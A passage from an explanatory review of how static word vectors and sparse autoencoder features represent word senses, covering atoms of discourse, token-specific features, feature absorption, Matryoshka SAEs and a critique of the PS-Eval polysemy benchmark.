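Arora and colleagues derived the weighted sum by assuming that the vectors fit the PMI values exactly, that no word occurs near both w₁ and w₂, and that the vectors of a word's neighbours scatter evenly around its own direction. The second assumption is reasonable for two random words, or for homonyms such as the two kinds of "bat". It is much less reasonable for related senses. People visit, praise and close a school whether they mean the building or the institution, so the two senses share many neighbours. The experiment's evidence is therefore strongest for words with unrelated meanings, which are only a small part of the vocabulary.

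### Atoms of discourse

The vector for "tie" can be written as a weighted sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, so knowing that it is such a sum is not enough to identify the vectors in it. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by assuming that the sums for different words share vectors. The clothing sense of "tie" appears in the same kind of passage as "shoe" and "jacket", so the sums for all three words might include the same vector.

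They based this on a simplified model of how text arises. At each point in a text there is a topic, or "discourse", which the model represents as a direction c that drifts slowly as the text goes on. The probability of a word depends on how well its vector lines up with c:

Pr(w | c) ∝ exp(c · v(w))

A direction close to "trousers" and "blouse" makes clothing words likely, and can stand in for the clothing sense of "tie". Arora and colleagues looked for about 2,000 such directions that would rebuild some 60,000 word vectors, with at most five directions for each word:

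v(w) = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₘAₘ + error

The directions A and the weights α are both unknown, so the sparse coding algorithm alternates between improving each to reduce the total squared error. The equation has the same form as an SAE's decoder, and the limit of five works like k in a TopK SAE. But there is no encoder, so the algorithm has to search for each word's weights.

Arora and colleagues called the directions atoms of discourse. The five for "tie" had these nearest words:

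| Words nearest to the atom | Sense of "tie" it could match |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | Article of clothing |
| season, teams, winning | Sports match |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | Drawn match |
| wires, cables, wiring | Unclear, perhaps fastening |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | None |

Arora and colleagues acknowledged that the last atom or two are often mistakes, as they are in this example. Two of the five atoms concern sport, and none is clearly about tying a knot. They also discarded around 100 atoms that seemed meaningless.

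The atoms represent topics rather than individual word senses. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) explains that learning a separate vector for every sense is difficult, so its method relies on the clothing senses of "tie" and "bow" both lying near one clothing atom. That atom distinguishes "tie" the garment from "tie" the drawn match, but it doesn't distinguish a tie from a waistcoat.

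*sense2vec* proposed giving each sense of a word its own vector, which raises the problem of how finely to divide the word. Mahabal, Roth and Mittal (2018) call this the fixed inventory problem in *Robust Handling of Polysemy via Sparse Representations*. A program that groups a word's contexts may split "whale" in two because some texts discuss whales as mammals and others as sea creatures, and one published set of vectors has ten senses for "november".

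### Testing the atoms against human judges

Arora and colleagues devised a test they called a police line-up to measure how well the atoms match senses. They had students describe each of the 704 WordNet senses of 200 words with eight related words. For the tool or weapon sense of "axe", these were "handle", "harvest", "cutting", "split", "tool", "wood", "battle" and "chop". The algorithm was given a word and 20 of these descriptions, and had to pick out the ones that described the word's own senses from random senses of other words.

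When the algorithm chose four senses, 63 percent of its choices were correct, and it found 70 percent of the true senses. Random choices would score about 18 and 20 percent, respectively. Among graduate students who took the same test, native English speakers scored between 75 and 90 percent, while those who had learned or used English for 7 to 10 years did about as well as the algorithm. Older methods, which cluster the words found around a target word, did little better than chance.

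This is a good result for a method that used no dictionary, but the line-up is an easy test of sense. The wrong answers come from other words, so they usually differ in topic from the right ones, and the descriptions consist more of words associated with a sense than of synonyms. The test also didn't require the algorithm to identify which sense a word has in a particular sentence.

Rare senses are harder to recover. Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, used links in Wikipedia to sort the uses of nouns into 34 broad classes, so that "lamb" belongs to both food and living things. They trained probes to predict a word's classes from its static vector. The best probes reached F-scores of about 0.79 (the F-score combines the share of answers that are correct with the share of correct answers found), against 0.27 for random guesses, but they did well mainly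 on frequent senses. The researchers also built artificial word vectors by summing a separate vector for each class. Sums with equal weights scored about 0.83, and sums weighted by frequency about 0.75. The ordinary vectors fall in between, which fits the finding that a rare sense gets more weight than its frequency alone would give it, but less than an equal share.

### A sparse autoencoder for word vectors

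Other researchers used similar methods to make static vectors easier to interpret. *Word Equations* (2020) traces sparse coding for this purpose back to 2015 and mentions a 2018 sparse autoencoder for word vectors.

In *xSense*, Chang, Chi and colleagues (2018) trained a sparse autoencoder on word2vec vectors and equated the columns of its decoder with atoms of discourse. Because "band" has the same static vector in every sentence, the autoencoder always gives it the same active features. Chang and colleagues therefore needed a second component to choose among the five most active features, which it did by comparing each with a weighted average of the vectors of the words in the sentence.

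For "band" in a sentence about a band with three vocalists, this component selected a feature whose nearest words included "punk" and "hiphop". For a band of electrical wire, it selected one near "inductor" and "chipset", which fits the topic of the sentence better than the sense of "band" as a strip. For "tie" in a question about how many knots someone could tie, it selected a feature near "unbeaten", "tiebreaker" and "victor".

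### Choosing WordNet senses with sparse contextual vectors

In a transformer such as BERT, each occurrence of a word has its own activation, or contextual vector. Berend (2020), in *Sparsity Makes Sense*, applied sparse coding to these vectors to label words with WordNet senses. He used SemCor, a corpus of about 800,000 tokens in which people had labelled about 226,000 with a sense. Sparse coding gave him a dictionary of 3,000 directions and, for each token, a short list of the active ones.

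The next step was to connect the directions to senses. For each direction b and sense s, Berend added up the activity of b on all tokens labelled s, turned the totals into proportions and computed a normalised PMI:

φ(b, s) = max(0, log[p(b, s) / (p(b)p(s))] / −log p(b, s))

Suppose a direction accounts for 1 percent of all activity and a sense for 0.1 percent. If they were unrelated, their combination would account for 0.001 percent, and φ would be 0. If the combination accounts for 0.05 percent, 50 times as much, φ is about 0.51. To label a new token, Berend took each sense WordNet lists for the word, multiplied the activity of each direction by its φ for that sense, and added up the results. The sense with the highest total became the label.

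On 7,253 test cases from five standard collections, this method reached an F-score of 75.7, or 78.8 with extra training data from WordNet's definitions. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense scores 65.2. A comparable earlier system, which averaged the original BERT vectors and used the same SemCor data, scored 73.8. So most of the improvement over choosing the most frequent sense comes from BERT's vectors, and sparse coding adds about two points.

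The scores show that the active directions together carry a good deal of information about senses, but not that any single direction stands for a sense, because each decision combines evidence from several directions and depends on human labels to link them to WordNet. The directions also carry grammatical information. When Berend used the same 3,000 directions to identify parts of speech, he got 91.8 percent right on one collection of texts, against 86.7 percent with averages of the original vectors.

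### Three levels of pattern in BERT

A year later, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained one dictionary on vectors from all 12 layers of a smaller BERT. They examined the individual directions by reading the texts that activated each one most, much as researchers now do with SAE features, and sorted the directions into three levels.

Word-level directions are strongest in the early layers. One responded to "left". At the bottom of the network, the texts that activated it most mixed "left his family" with "left wing" and "left hand", but by layer 4 they used "left" only as a verb. Using this direction alone, a simple classifier could tell the verb from other uses of "left" with an F-score of 96.5 percent, slightly better than a BERT model trained for the task.

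Sentence-level directions become active in the middle layers and respond to a pattern across several words. One responded to lists of adjectives, as in reviews that call an album "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling". Its activity was 9.5 on the original sentence, 9.2 with other positive adjectives, 8.2 with mostly negative ones and 0 on an unrelated sentence. Another responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as inches followed by centimetres. None of the 200 texts that activated it most fitted that pattern at layer 6, but 95.5 percent did at layer 10.

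Some directions respond to long-range patterns, which span a longer passage. One was active when a text repeated itself, whatever the repeated words were, and another was active at the beginning of a biography.

Yun and colleagues said the word-level directions separate the meanings of ambiguous words, but their numerical test for "left" only separates a verb from other parts of speech. They labelled this direction "leaving, exiting", yet 3 of the 15 top texts they list for layer 4 use the verb differently: a man left everything to his son, a story was left unfinished, and a government left thousands unemployed. Their label for the "light" direction refers to the light that makes things visible, but its top texts include a light-brown Volkswagen, a light-industrial building and a toy factory called Early Light. This looks more like a direction for the word than for one of its senses. Another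 direction, which they labelled as vegetation, had top texts about both trees and plants, so it may follow a meaning across different words.

### Why contextual vectors pose a different problem

Static vectors mix senses because each word has one vector for all its occurrences. For example, *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a method that creates a static vector by averaging a word's contextual vectors over many sentences. If 70 percent of the sentences with "tie" are about clothing and 30 percent are about drawn matches, the result is exactly 0.7 times the average clothing vector plus 0.3 times the average match vector. Sparse coding tries to separate this sum back into its parts.

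The starting vector for the token "tie" may well mix its clothing and football senses, but by the middle layers the context has often separated them into different activations. In "she wore a silk tie", the activation for "tie" is therefore not an average over sentences about clothes and sentences about football. It still mixes together everything the model represents about that one occurrence.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vectors vary in BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo. In every layer of all three, the best single static vector explained less than 5 percent of the variation on average. If a model switched between two fixed vectors for "tie", one for each sense, a single direction would explain at least half of the variation. These models therefore don't just select a word's vector from a short list of senses,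 and an SAE trained on their activations has to account for much more than senses.

In "the match ended in a tie", an SAE could reconstruct part of the activation for "tie" with a feature for the word itself, a drawn result, sport, nouns or the position at the end of a sentence. All of these features would be useful for reconstruction, but only the one for a drawn result tracks a word sense. The success of sparse coding on static vectors gives little reason to expect that feature rather than the others.

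Sparse coding of word vectors and SAEs also tend to learn different directions because their training data differ. Arora and colleagues' dictionary had 2,000 atoms for 60,000 words, and each word had one vector regardless of its frequency. With five atoms per word, each atom served about 150 words on average, so an atom for "tie" alone would have been wasteful. An SAE trains on running text, where a common word can occur many thousands of times, so a feature that responds only to that word may still reduce the total error. Yun and colleagues gave frequent words less weight in training to limit this effect, but the standard SAE objective weights every occurrence equally.

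## Features that respond to particular tokens

Many SAE features respond to one token, or to a short string of tokens, wherever it occurs. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) tried to count such features in a popular set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. Most of their results concern layer 8 of the model's 12, where one might expect the activations to hold more than the identity of the latest word.

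### Testing features one token at a time

Dooms and Wilhelm ran each token in GPT-2's vocabulary through the model separately, preceded only by the beginning-of-text marker, and recorded which features became active. With no other context, any response must come from the token itself.

About 76 percent of the layer 8 features responded to at least one token on its own. Dooms and Wilhelm used these responses to predict which tokens activate each feature. They predicted the top token correctly for 39 percent of these features, and at least one token correctly for 66 percent. They estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the features reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70 percent reconstruct common pairs of tokens. The two groups overlap, since a common pair usually consists of common tokens.

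They also examined the first 21 features of the layer 8 SAE by hand. Nine responded to a single word or word fragment, such as "told", "example" or "Ste", and four to a small set of words, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Some of the others responded to token pairs, such as the "s" after a number in "20s". They could not interpret two of the features.

Token features are more specific in larger SAEs. Dooms and Wilhelm repeated the test on SAEs of different sizes. In the smallest, each feature had to respond to many tokens. In medium-sized ones, each responded to a handful, and in the largest, many responded to only one or a few. Adding features to an SAE therefore doesn't necessarily produce more features for meanings, though it could still help separate the senses of a word.

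The test probably overstates how many features track a token regardless of its meaning. Without context, a model may well treat "bank" as the financial kind, because that use is more common. A feature for the financial sense could then respond to "bank" alone, even if it does not respond to "river bank". The 76 percent figure is therefore closer to an upper bound on the share of single-token features than to an estimate.

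A stricter definition gives a very different count for the same SAEs. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined each feature's 20 strongest activations. They required that at least 60 percent of these be on the same complete word, ignoring capitals and endings, and that the second strongest activation be at most 70 percent of the strongest. Only 364 features across all 12 layers of GPT-2 small met both criteria, including 331 in the first layer and one in layer 8.

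But the second requirement excludes some obvious cases. A feature equally active on "told" in 20 different texts would fail, because its two strongest activations would be the same. The strict count also leaves out features for word fragments and for small sets of tokens. It includes only unusually clean examples, so it doesn't refute the estimate of 35 to 45 percent.

### Why frequent strings get so many features

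Training minimises the average error over all the tokens in a corpus, so a feature's usefulness depends on how often it reduces the error as well as by how much. If a feature for "told" reduces the error by 1 unit each time the word occurs, and the word makes up 1 in 2,000 tokens, the feature lowers the average error by 0.0005 units. A feature for an idea that comes up once in 2 million tokens would have to reduce the error by 1,000 units each time to have the same effect.

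Dooms and Wilhelm found that many short strings in a large collection of web pages were more than a million times as common as an arbitrary string of the same length. The SAEs they studied reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones and with fewer active features, as one would expect if the SAEs had in effect memorised the common tokens.

The strict single-token features of Cho and colleagues show a similar pattern. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, 5.7 percent of them belong to the 1,000 most common tokens, 66.5 percent to the next 9,000, and 27.8 percent to the remaining 40,000 or so. The 10,000 most common tokens are therefore about ten times as likely as rarer ones to have their own feature, though the top 1,000 are no more likely to have one than the next 9,000.

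Dooms and Wilhelm compared ordinary activations in GPT-2 small with those the model produced when it could read only the last few tokens. Three tokens were generally enough to produce a similar activation, even in later layers. Activations in this model therefore depend mainly on nearby tokens, so a feature for a short string is useful often and also accounts for much of the activation each time.

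In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of frequency by using artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE on this data, each with 3,200 features. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. When some were far more common than others, as in real text, it recovered 43 percent, almost all of them the most common ones.

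The other three types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions in the uneven data, although they explained about 71 percent of the variation. They also recovered almost none in the even data, so uneven frequency isn't their only problem.

### A lookup table for tokens

If token identity takes up so many features, an obvious remedy is to store it somewhere else. Dooms and Wilhelm added a table with one vector T(t) for each token t, so that the reconstruction becomes

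x̂ = Df + c + T(t)

Each vector in the table starts as the activation the model produces for its token without context, and training then adjusts it. The features need to account only for what the context changes. The encoder stays the same, so researchers can compute the features of a new text as before.

With the table, the SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality using about 25 percent fewer active features, and they trained 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5 percent of their features responded to any single token. The method also helped in three layers of Pythia 1.4B, a larger open model, though Dooms and Wilhelm trained those SAEs only briefly.

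There is less evidence that the remaining features are more meaningful. Dooms and Wilhelm rated features without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). The average was 1.7 for a TopK SAE and 3.0 for its counterpart with a table. For the older ReLU design, the averages were 1.1 and 2.9. But they rated only 20 features per SAE and call the results preliminary. The public SAE they had started with, which has no table, scored 2.5, so part of the improvement may reflect weak baselines.

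In their notes on the first 25 or so features of the TopK SAE with a table, only one feature followed the overall theme of a text, which was film plots. Most of the others responded to parts of words or to short patterns, such as "in the" plus any token, or a number followed by "feet" or "meters". The table removed most of the single-token features, but many of their replacements depend on slightly longer strings.

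### Feature splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can also change what the general features respond to. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one, as when a mathematics feature in a small SAE becomes separate algebra and geometry features in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, described a more troublesome variant called feature absorption, in which the broad feature remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover, and narrower features respond to those instead.

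Chanin and colleagues studied both with a task that has a clear answer, naming the first letter of a word. They showed Google's Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then had it name the first letter of another word. They trained a probe for each letter and looked for the SAE features that best matched it.

One SAE had two features for the letter L, one for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and one for tokens that begin with a capital "L". This splitting does little harm, because both features are easy to find and together they cover both forms of the letter.

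Absorption occurred with the letter S. One feature in layer 3 appeared to detect words that start with S (its F-score was 0.81), but it did not activate on "short", a word the model can spell. A second feature, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", activated instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe for S about a fifth as much as the main S feature's did. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much information about the first letter.

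Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by removing the "short" feature's contribution and measuring how strongly the model still favoured the correct letter. Removing this feature had a far larger effect than removing any other. Removing everything in the feature except its S component had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why a feature for words that start with S can fail to activate on "short". Suppose the activation for "short" contains 1 unit along a direction for words that start with S and 1 unit along a perpendicular direction for everything else about the word. With a separate feature for each direction, the penalty is 2λ. With a single feature along their combined direction, it is only about 1.41λ, because the combined vector has length √2. The S feature must then stay inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would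 include the S component twice.

The calculation resembles the earlier one for "central bank", except that "short" always starts with S, while "bank" often occurs without "central". Chanin and colleagues showed in a small artificial example that this one-way dependence is enough to make an SAE merge directions. The SAE recovered four directions perfectly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, one feature represented both, and the other feature did not fire when both were present.

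Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds that Google had published for Gemma 2 2B and some trained for the study on two other models. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The measured rates are probably too low, because a case counted only if the main features didn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominated. The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has already moved the information about the letter to a later token.

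Absorption complicates the tests for sense features. A feature that seems to track the financial sense of "bank" may be inactive on "lender" because it depends on the string "bank", or because a separate feature for "lender" has absorbed the financial component. To distinguish these cases, a researcher should check which features are active on "lender" and whether their directions share a component with the first feature's direction.

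### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its features and has to reconstruct each activation several times, using a longer portion of the list each time. In their main experiment, the portions contained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536 features. Training minimises the sum of the five errors:

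L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

The first 2,048 features must reconstruct the input without the rest, and there are too few of them to give one to every word. If they include a general feature for S and the feature for "short" comes later in the list, turning off the S feature on "short" would increase the first error. The later feature can't offset that increase, so the general feature stays active.

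In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not respond to "Lily", which had a separate feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a feature for "Lily" and a general female-word feature that also responded to "Lily".

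Bussmann and colleagues used the first-letter test to compare a Matryoshka SAE with a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variation in the activations (70 rather than 72 percent) and took about 50 percent longer to train. The first-letter test remains a standard benchmark and also appears in *Tree SAE* (2026), a more recent attempt to organise features into a hierarchy.

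This is a large improvement, but the general feature in this test tracks a word's first letter, which has nothing to do with its meaning. The female words are more encouraging, because "she" and "Lily" have no spelling in common. Even so, training a Matryoshka SAE does no more than training any other SAE to favor a meaning over an equally useful spelling.

### Whether models depend on token features

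A feature can respond reliably to a token even if the model doesn't use the feature. Cho and colleagues tested for use by deleting features in five models from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families, and ran a smaller test on GPT-2. They selected features whose direction was close to one token's vector in the model's input table and much further from every other token's. Wherever such a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the activation and let the model continue. They then measured the change in the same token's logit, the score the model gives it as a candidate for the next output.

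In 178 of the 208 layers tested, deleting single-token features lowered this score significantly more than deleting other features of similar strength from the same SAE. Deletions in early layers mainly disturbed the layers that followed, while those in late layers changed the output directly.

Many of these effects are very small. The median drop for Google's SAEs on Gemma 2 2B was 0.0024, which lowers the odds of the token by about a quarter of 1 percent, so "necessary" is a strong word for it. For LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the median drop was 0.37, which lowers the odds by almost a third. The measure also captures only one use of a token's identity, which is to predict the same token again. A model that has just read "told" is more likely to use the word to work out who told whom what.

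How much a token feature matters also depends on the SAE it comes from. Cho and colleagues found 474 cases in which two SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, one from Google and one of the BatchTopK type, both had a feature for the same token. For each feature, they counted how many later layers its deletion significantly disturbed. If the two counts differed by no more than two, they treated the SAEs as agreeing:

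| Type of token | Cases | Different tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics | 183 | 44 | 93% |
| Content words | 202 | 91 | 48% |
| Function words | 85 | 21 | 29% |

The remaining four cases were numbers. Tokens such as "mathbf", a command for bold type in mathematical documents, occur in a narrow range of contexts, which may limit how SAEs can represent them. Cho and colleagues suggest that function words are so frequent that several features can jointly represent them, and that different SAEs divide them among features differently. The percentages are less precise than they look, because the same token often appears in several layers and the 85 cases for function words involve only 21 tokens.

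One of those function words is "al", which is usually part of "et al." In layer 22, deleting its feature lowered the score by 0.38 with Google's SAE and by 2.72 with the other. Google's feature is labeled "the word et", although the token is "al", while the other feature's label refers to the citation abbreviation "et al." A researcher's conclusions about what the feature tracks and how much it matters would therefore depend on which SAE they used.

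### Labels for features of untrained networks

If token features are common and easy to label correctly, an untrained network should also yield features with good labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features from each SAE and score the labels by fuzzing.

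For the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, even when Heap and colleagues also randomised the input table, so that the vector for "bank" had no learned connection to the vector for "lender". When they instead gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. A network can therefore get good label scores without having learned anything, as long as each token has the same vector each time, which seems to be necessary.

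A network with random weights gives "bank" the same starting vector in every text, and an SAE can find traces of that vector in later layers. If the texts that activate the resulting feature are mostly financial, a labelling model could easily describe it as "financial institutions", and the label would score well for the reasons that apply to any "bank" feature. The network has no concept of finance, so the label's meaning comes from the people who wrote the texts and from the labelling model.

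Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, which suggests that later features depend less on particular tokens. In the random models, features remained specific to one or a few tokens in every layer. The label scores did not reflect this difference. They therefore recommend comparing SAEs with random baselines and directly measuring how abstract the features are. They stress that their results don't show that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models. In the smallest models, label scores were also noticeably lower for random weights than for trained ones.

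Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. Using activations from the trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from their random starting values. Labels for these SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high label score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned a concept or that the SAE has found the directions the model uses.

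### Token features as accurate descriptions

Dooms and Wilhelm call token features uninteresting, but these features may still be accurate. A model has to represent the word it has just processed, so an SAE feature for "told" may reflect what the activation contains.

Their own measurements support this. They compared the activation at the end of ordinary texts with the activation each vocabulary token produces on its own. In more than 20 percent of cases, the closest match was the text's last token or a variant that differed only in capitals or spaces. This held in every layer and model they tested, including Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. In the other cases, context had moved the activation closer to a different token.

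A feature that reliably responds to one token can still have a misleading label. For example, a feature that responds to the word "bank", whatever its meaning, might be labelled "financial institutions". With an accurate label, such a feature is useful for studying how a model copies or spells words.

Some features do not depend on common strings. About 24 percent of the layer 8 features in GPT-2 small responded to no single token. Dooms and Wilhelm also tested the 212,000 most common strings of up to six tokens, and a minority of features responded to none of them. They describe these features as semantically more interesting, though a feature could also miss all the strings because it tracks a rarer one. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.5 9B. They judged that 17 percent of an ordinary SAE's features tracked a high-level concept that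 no simple surface rule could explain. That share doubled for an SAE trained on averages over longer passages.

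## Tests of whether features separate the senses of one word

A feature that is active on every "bank" doesn't distinguish a lender from a riverside, but a token usually activates dozens of features at once, and some of them may depend on the word's meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called PS-Eval to test whether they do. Several of its scores are no better than those of a dictionary that ignores meaning, even though they look respectable.

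### How PS-Eval works

PS-Eval takes its sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context benchmark. Minegishi and colleagues chose words that are a single token in GPT-2 small and assembled 1,112 pairs, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings. In one of the different pairs, astronauts walk in outer "space" and someone has a "space" between his teeth. The test of each pair has four steps:

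1. Add a short phrase that repeats the word. The researchers' slides, *Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, show "The space between his teeth" followed by "The space means".
2. Run both texts through the language model and collect the activation at the repeated word.
3. Pass each activation through the SAE and find the most active feature.
4. Predict "same meaning" if both texts have the same top feature and "different meaning" if they don't.

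With the repetition, clues such as "teeth" come before the "space" that the test measures. But the added phrase also makes the last few tokens identical in both texts, and Dooms and Wilhelm found that the last three tokens largely determine an activation in GPT-2 small. The prompt may therefore make two senses look more alike than they would in ordinary text. The added phrase also puts verbs where a noun belongs, as in "The save means".

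Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and accuracy is the share of all pairs classified correctly.

### What a dictionary that ignores meaning would score

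Suppose a dictionary always gives a word the same top feature. It gets all 556 same-meaning pairs right and all 556 different-meaning pairs wrong, so its recall is 1, its specificity 0 and its accuracy 0.5. Precision is also 0.5, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

If the top feature were chosen at random from 24,576 features, the size of the SAEs in most of the experiments, two texts would almost never have the same top feature. Specificity would be above 0.9999, recall and F1 would be close to 0, and accuracy would again be 0.5. Minegishi and colleagues made a similar calculation and warned against relying on specificity alone.

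F1 can mislead in the same way. Suppose a dictionary's top feature repeats in a fraction q of pairs, regardless of whether the word's meaning is the same. Its recall is then q, its specificity is 1 − q and its F1 score is q/(q + 0.5). F1 therefore rises as the features respond less to context, while specificity rises as they change more often for any reason. Accuracy is the safer measure because it stays at 0.5 for every value of q.

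The table compares these two baselines with three SAEs that Minegishi and colleagues trained on layer 4 of GPT-2 small and three that other researchers had published. For the layer 4 SAEs, specificity and accuracy are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

| Dictionary | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same feature every time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
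| Random feature | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| ReLU, layer 4 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| JumpReLU, layer 4 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| TopK with k = 384, layer 4 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Public SAE, GPT-2 small | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Public SAE, Pythia 70M | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Public SAE, Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The public SAE for GPT-2 small reaches 66 percent accuracy on Word-in-Context, which is clearly better than chance. This result is stronger than it first appears, because people matched the labels only about 80 percent of the time. But in 62 percent of the pairs in which the word's meanings differ, the SAE's top feature is the same for both uses.

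The public SAEs for Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B show almost no ability to separate senses on this test. With 1,112 pairs, chance alone moves accuracy by about 0.015 in either direction, so an accuracy of 0.52 is compatible with guessing. Their F1 scores of about 0.6 are misleading, because a dictionary that ignored meaning but repeated its top feature as often as the Gemma SAE does would score 0.59.

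### Width, activation function and depth

SAEs with more features were more accurate, up to a point. On layer 4, accuracy rose from 0.60 with 6,144 features to 0.67 with 49,152, and was 0.66 with twice that many. On layer 6, it rose from 0.50 to 0.67 over the same range, with most of the gain between the two smallest sizes. The differences among the largest SAEs are small enough to be due to chance.

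Minegishi and colleagues ranked ReLU above JumpReLU and JumpReLU above TopK by F1 score. One might expect the reverse, since the newer designs reconstruct activations more efficiently. They reasonably conclude that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better separation of senses, but the ranking itself is weakly supported. An autoencoder that always chose the same feature would match JumpReLU's F1 score of 0.67, and JumpReLU's recall and specificity show that it did almost exactly that. TopK with k = 384 had a slightly lower F1 score but an accuracy of about 67 percent. The same TopK design was only about 52 percent accurate on layer 6.

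Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The standard ReLU SAE has an accuracy of 0.66 in the width experiment, but its recall and F1 score in the comparison of activation functions imply an accuracy of 0.72. One JumpReLU result for layer 6 combines a recall of 0.95 with an F1 score of 0.62, which would require 619 wrong answers on different-meaning pairs, but there are only 556 such pairs.

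These SAEs were also much less sparse than usual. The ReLU version averaged 531 active features per token and the JumpReLU version 729, although a GPT-2 small activation has only 768 dimensions. The SAEs for GPT-4o and Qwen3 described earlier have between 64 and 160 active. The ranking may not hold for SAEs that sparse.

Specificity improved from around layer 6 of GPT-2 small onwards. It was also higher for SAEs trained on the attention module's output than for those trained on the MLP's output or the full activation. Minegishi and colleagues concluded that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish senses. This is plausible, because attention brings in context and its output doesn't directly include the word's own starting vector. But the attention SAE also had the lowest F1 score, and a dictionary that ignores meaning also gains specificity and loses F1 if its top feature changes more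 often. When q, the chance that the top feature stays the same, falls from 0.9 to 0.5, specificity rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and F1 drops from 0.64 to 0.5.

Minegishi and colleagues also found that two senses of a word are further apart in feature values than in the original activations. They measured this only on pairs with different meanings. Sparse codes can also be far apart for two uses with the same meaning, so the result needs a comparison with same-meaning pairs.

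### What the top feature represents

Minegishi and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether the top features reflect meaning. This method multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find which next tokens the feature promotes. The results for "space" look convincing. The feature for the astronaut sentence promotes "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while the feature for the gap between the teeth promotes "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

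The results for "ball" are less convincing. In one sentence the ball is a dance, and in the other it rolls into a corner pocket. The top tokens for the feature from the dance sentence are "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine", "park", "asso" and "asted". Minegishi and colleagues read "park" as a sign of a social gathering, but nothing in the list suggests dancing. A simpler explanation is that the feature helps to complete words that begin with "ball", such as "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". The feature from the other sentence promotes "handler" and "player", which fit the sporting sense but also often follow "ball" in compounds. PS-Eval still counts the pair as a success because the two features differ.

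"Save" has a similar problem. In a sentence about someone saving old family photographs in a drawer, the top tokens include "Cache", which Minegishi and colleagues connect with saving computer data.

The test can also miss features that do separate senses. Suppose a feature for the token "bank" has a value of 10 in two sentences, while a finance feature has a value of 6 in the first and a river feature has a value of 6 in the second. The dictionary separates the two senses, but PS-Eval compares only the top feature, which is "bank" in both sentences, so it predicts that the meaning is the same. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may have little to do with the word's meaning, and suggest comparing the whole set of feature values instead.

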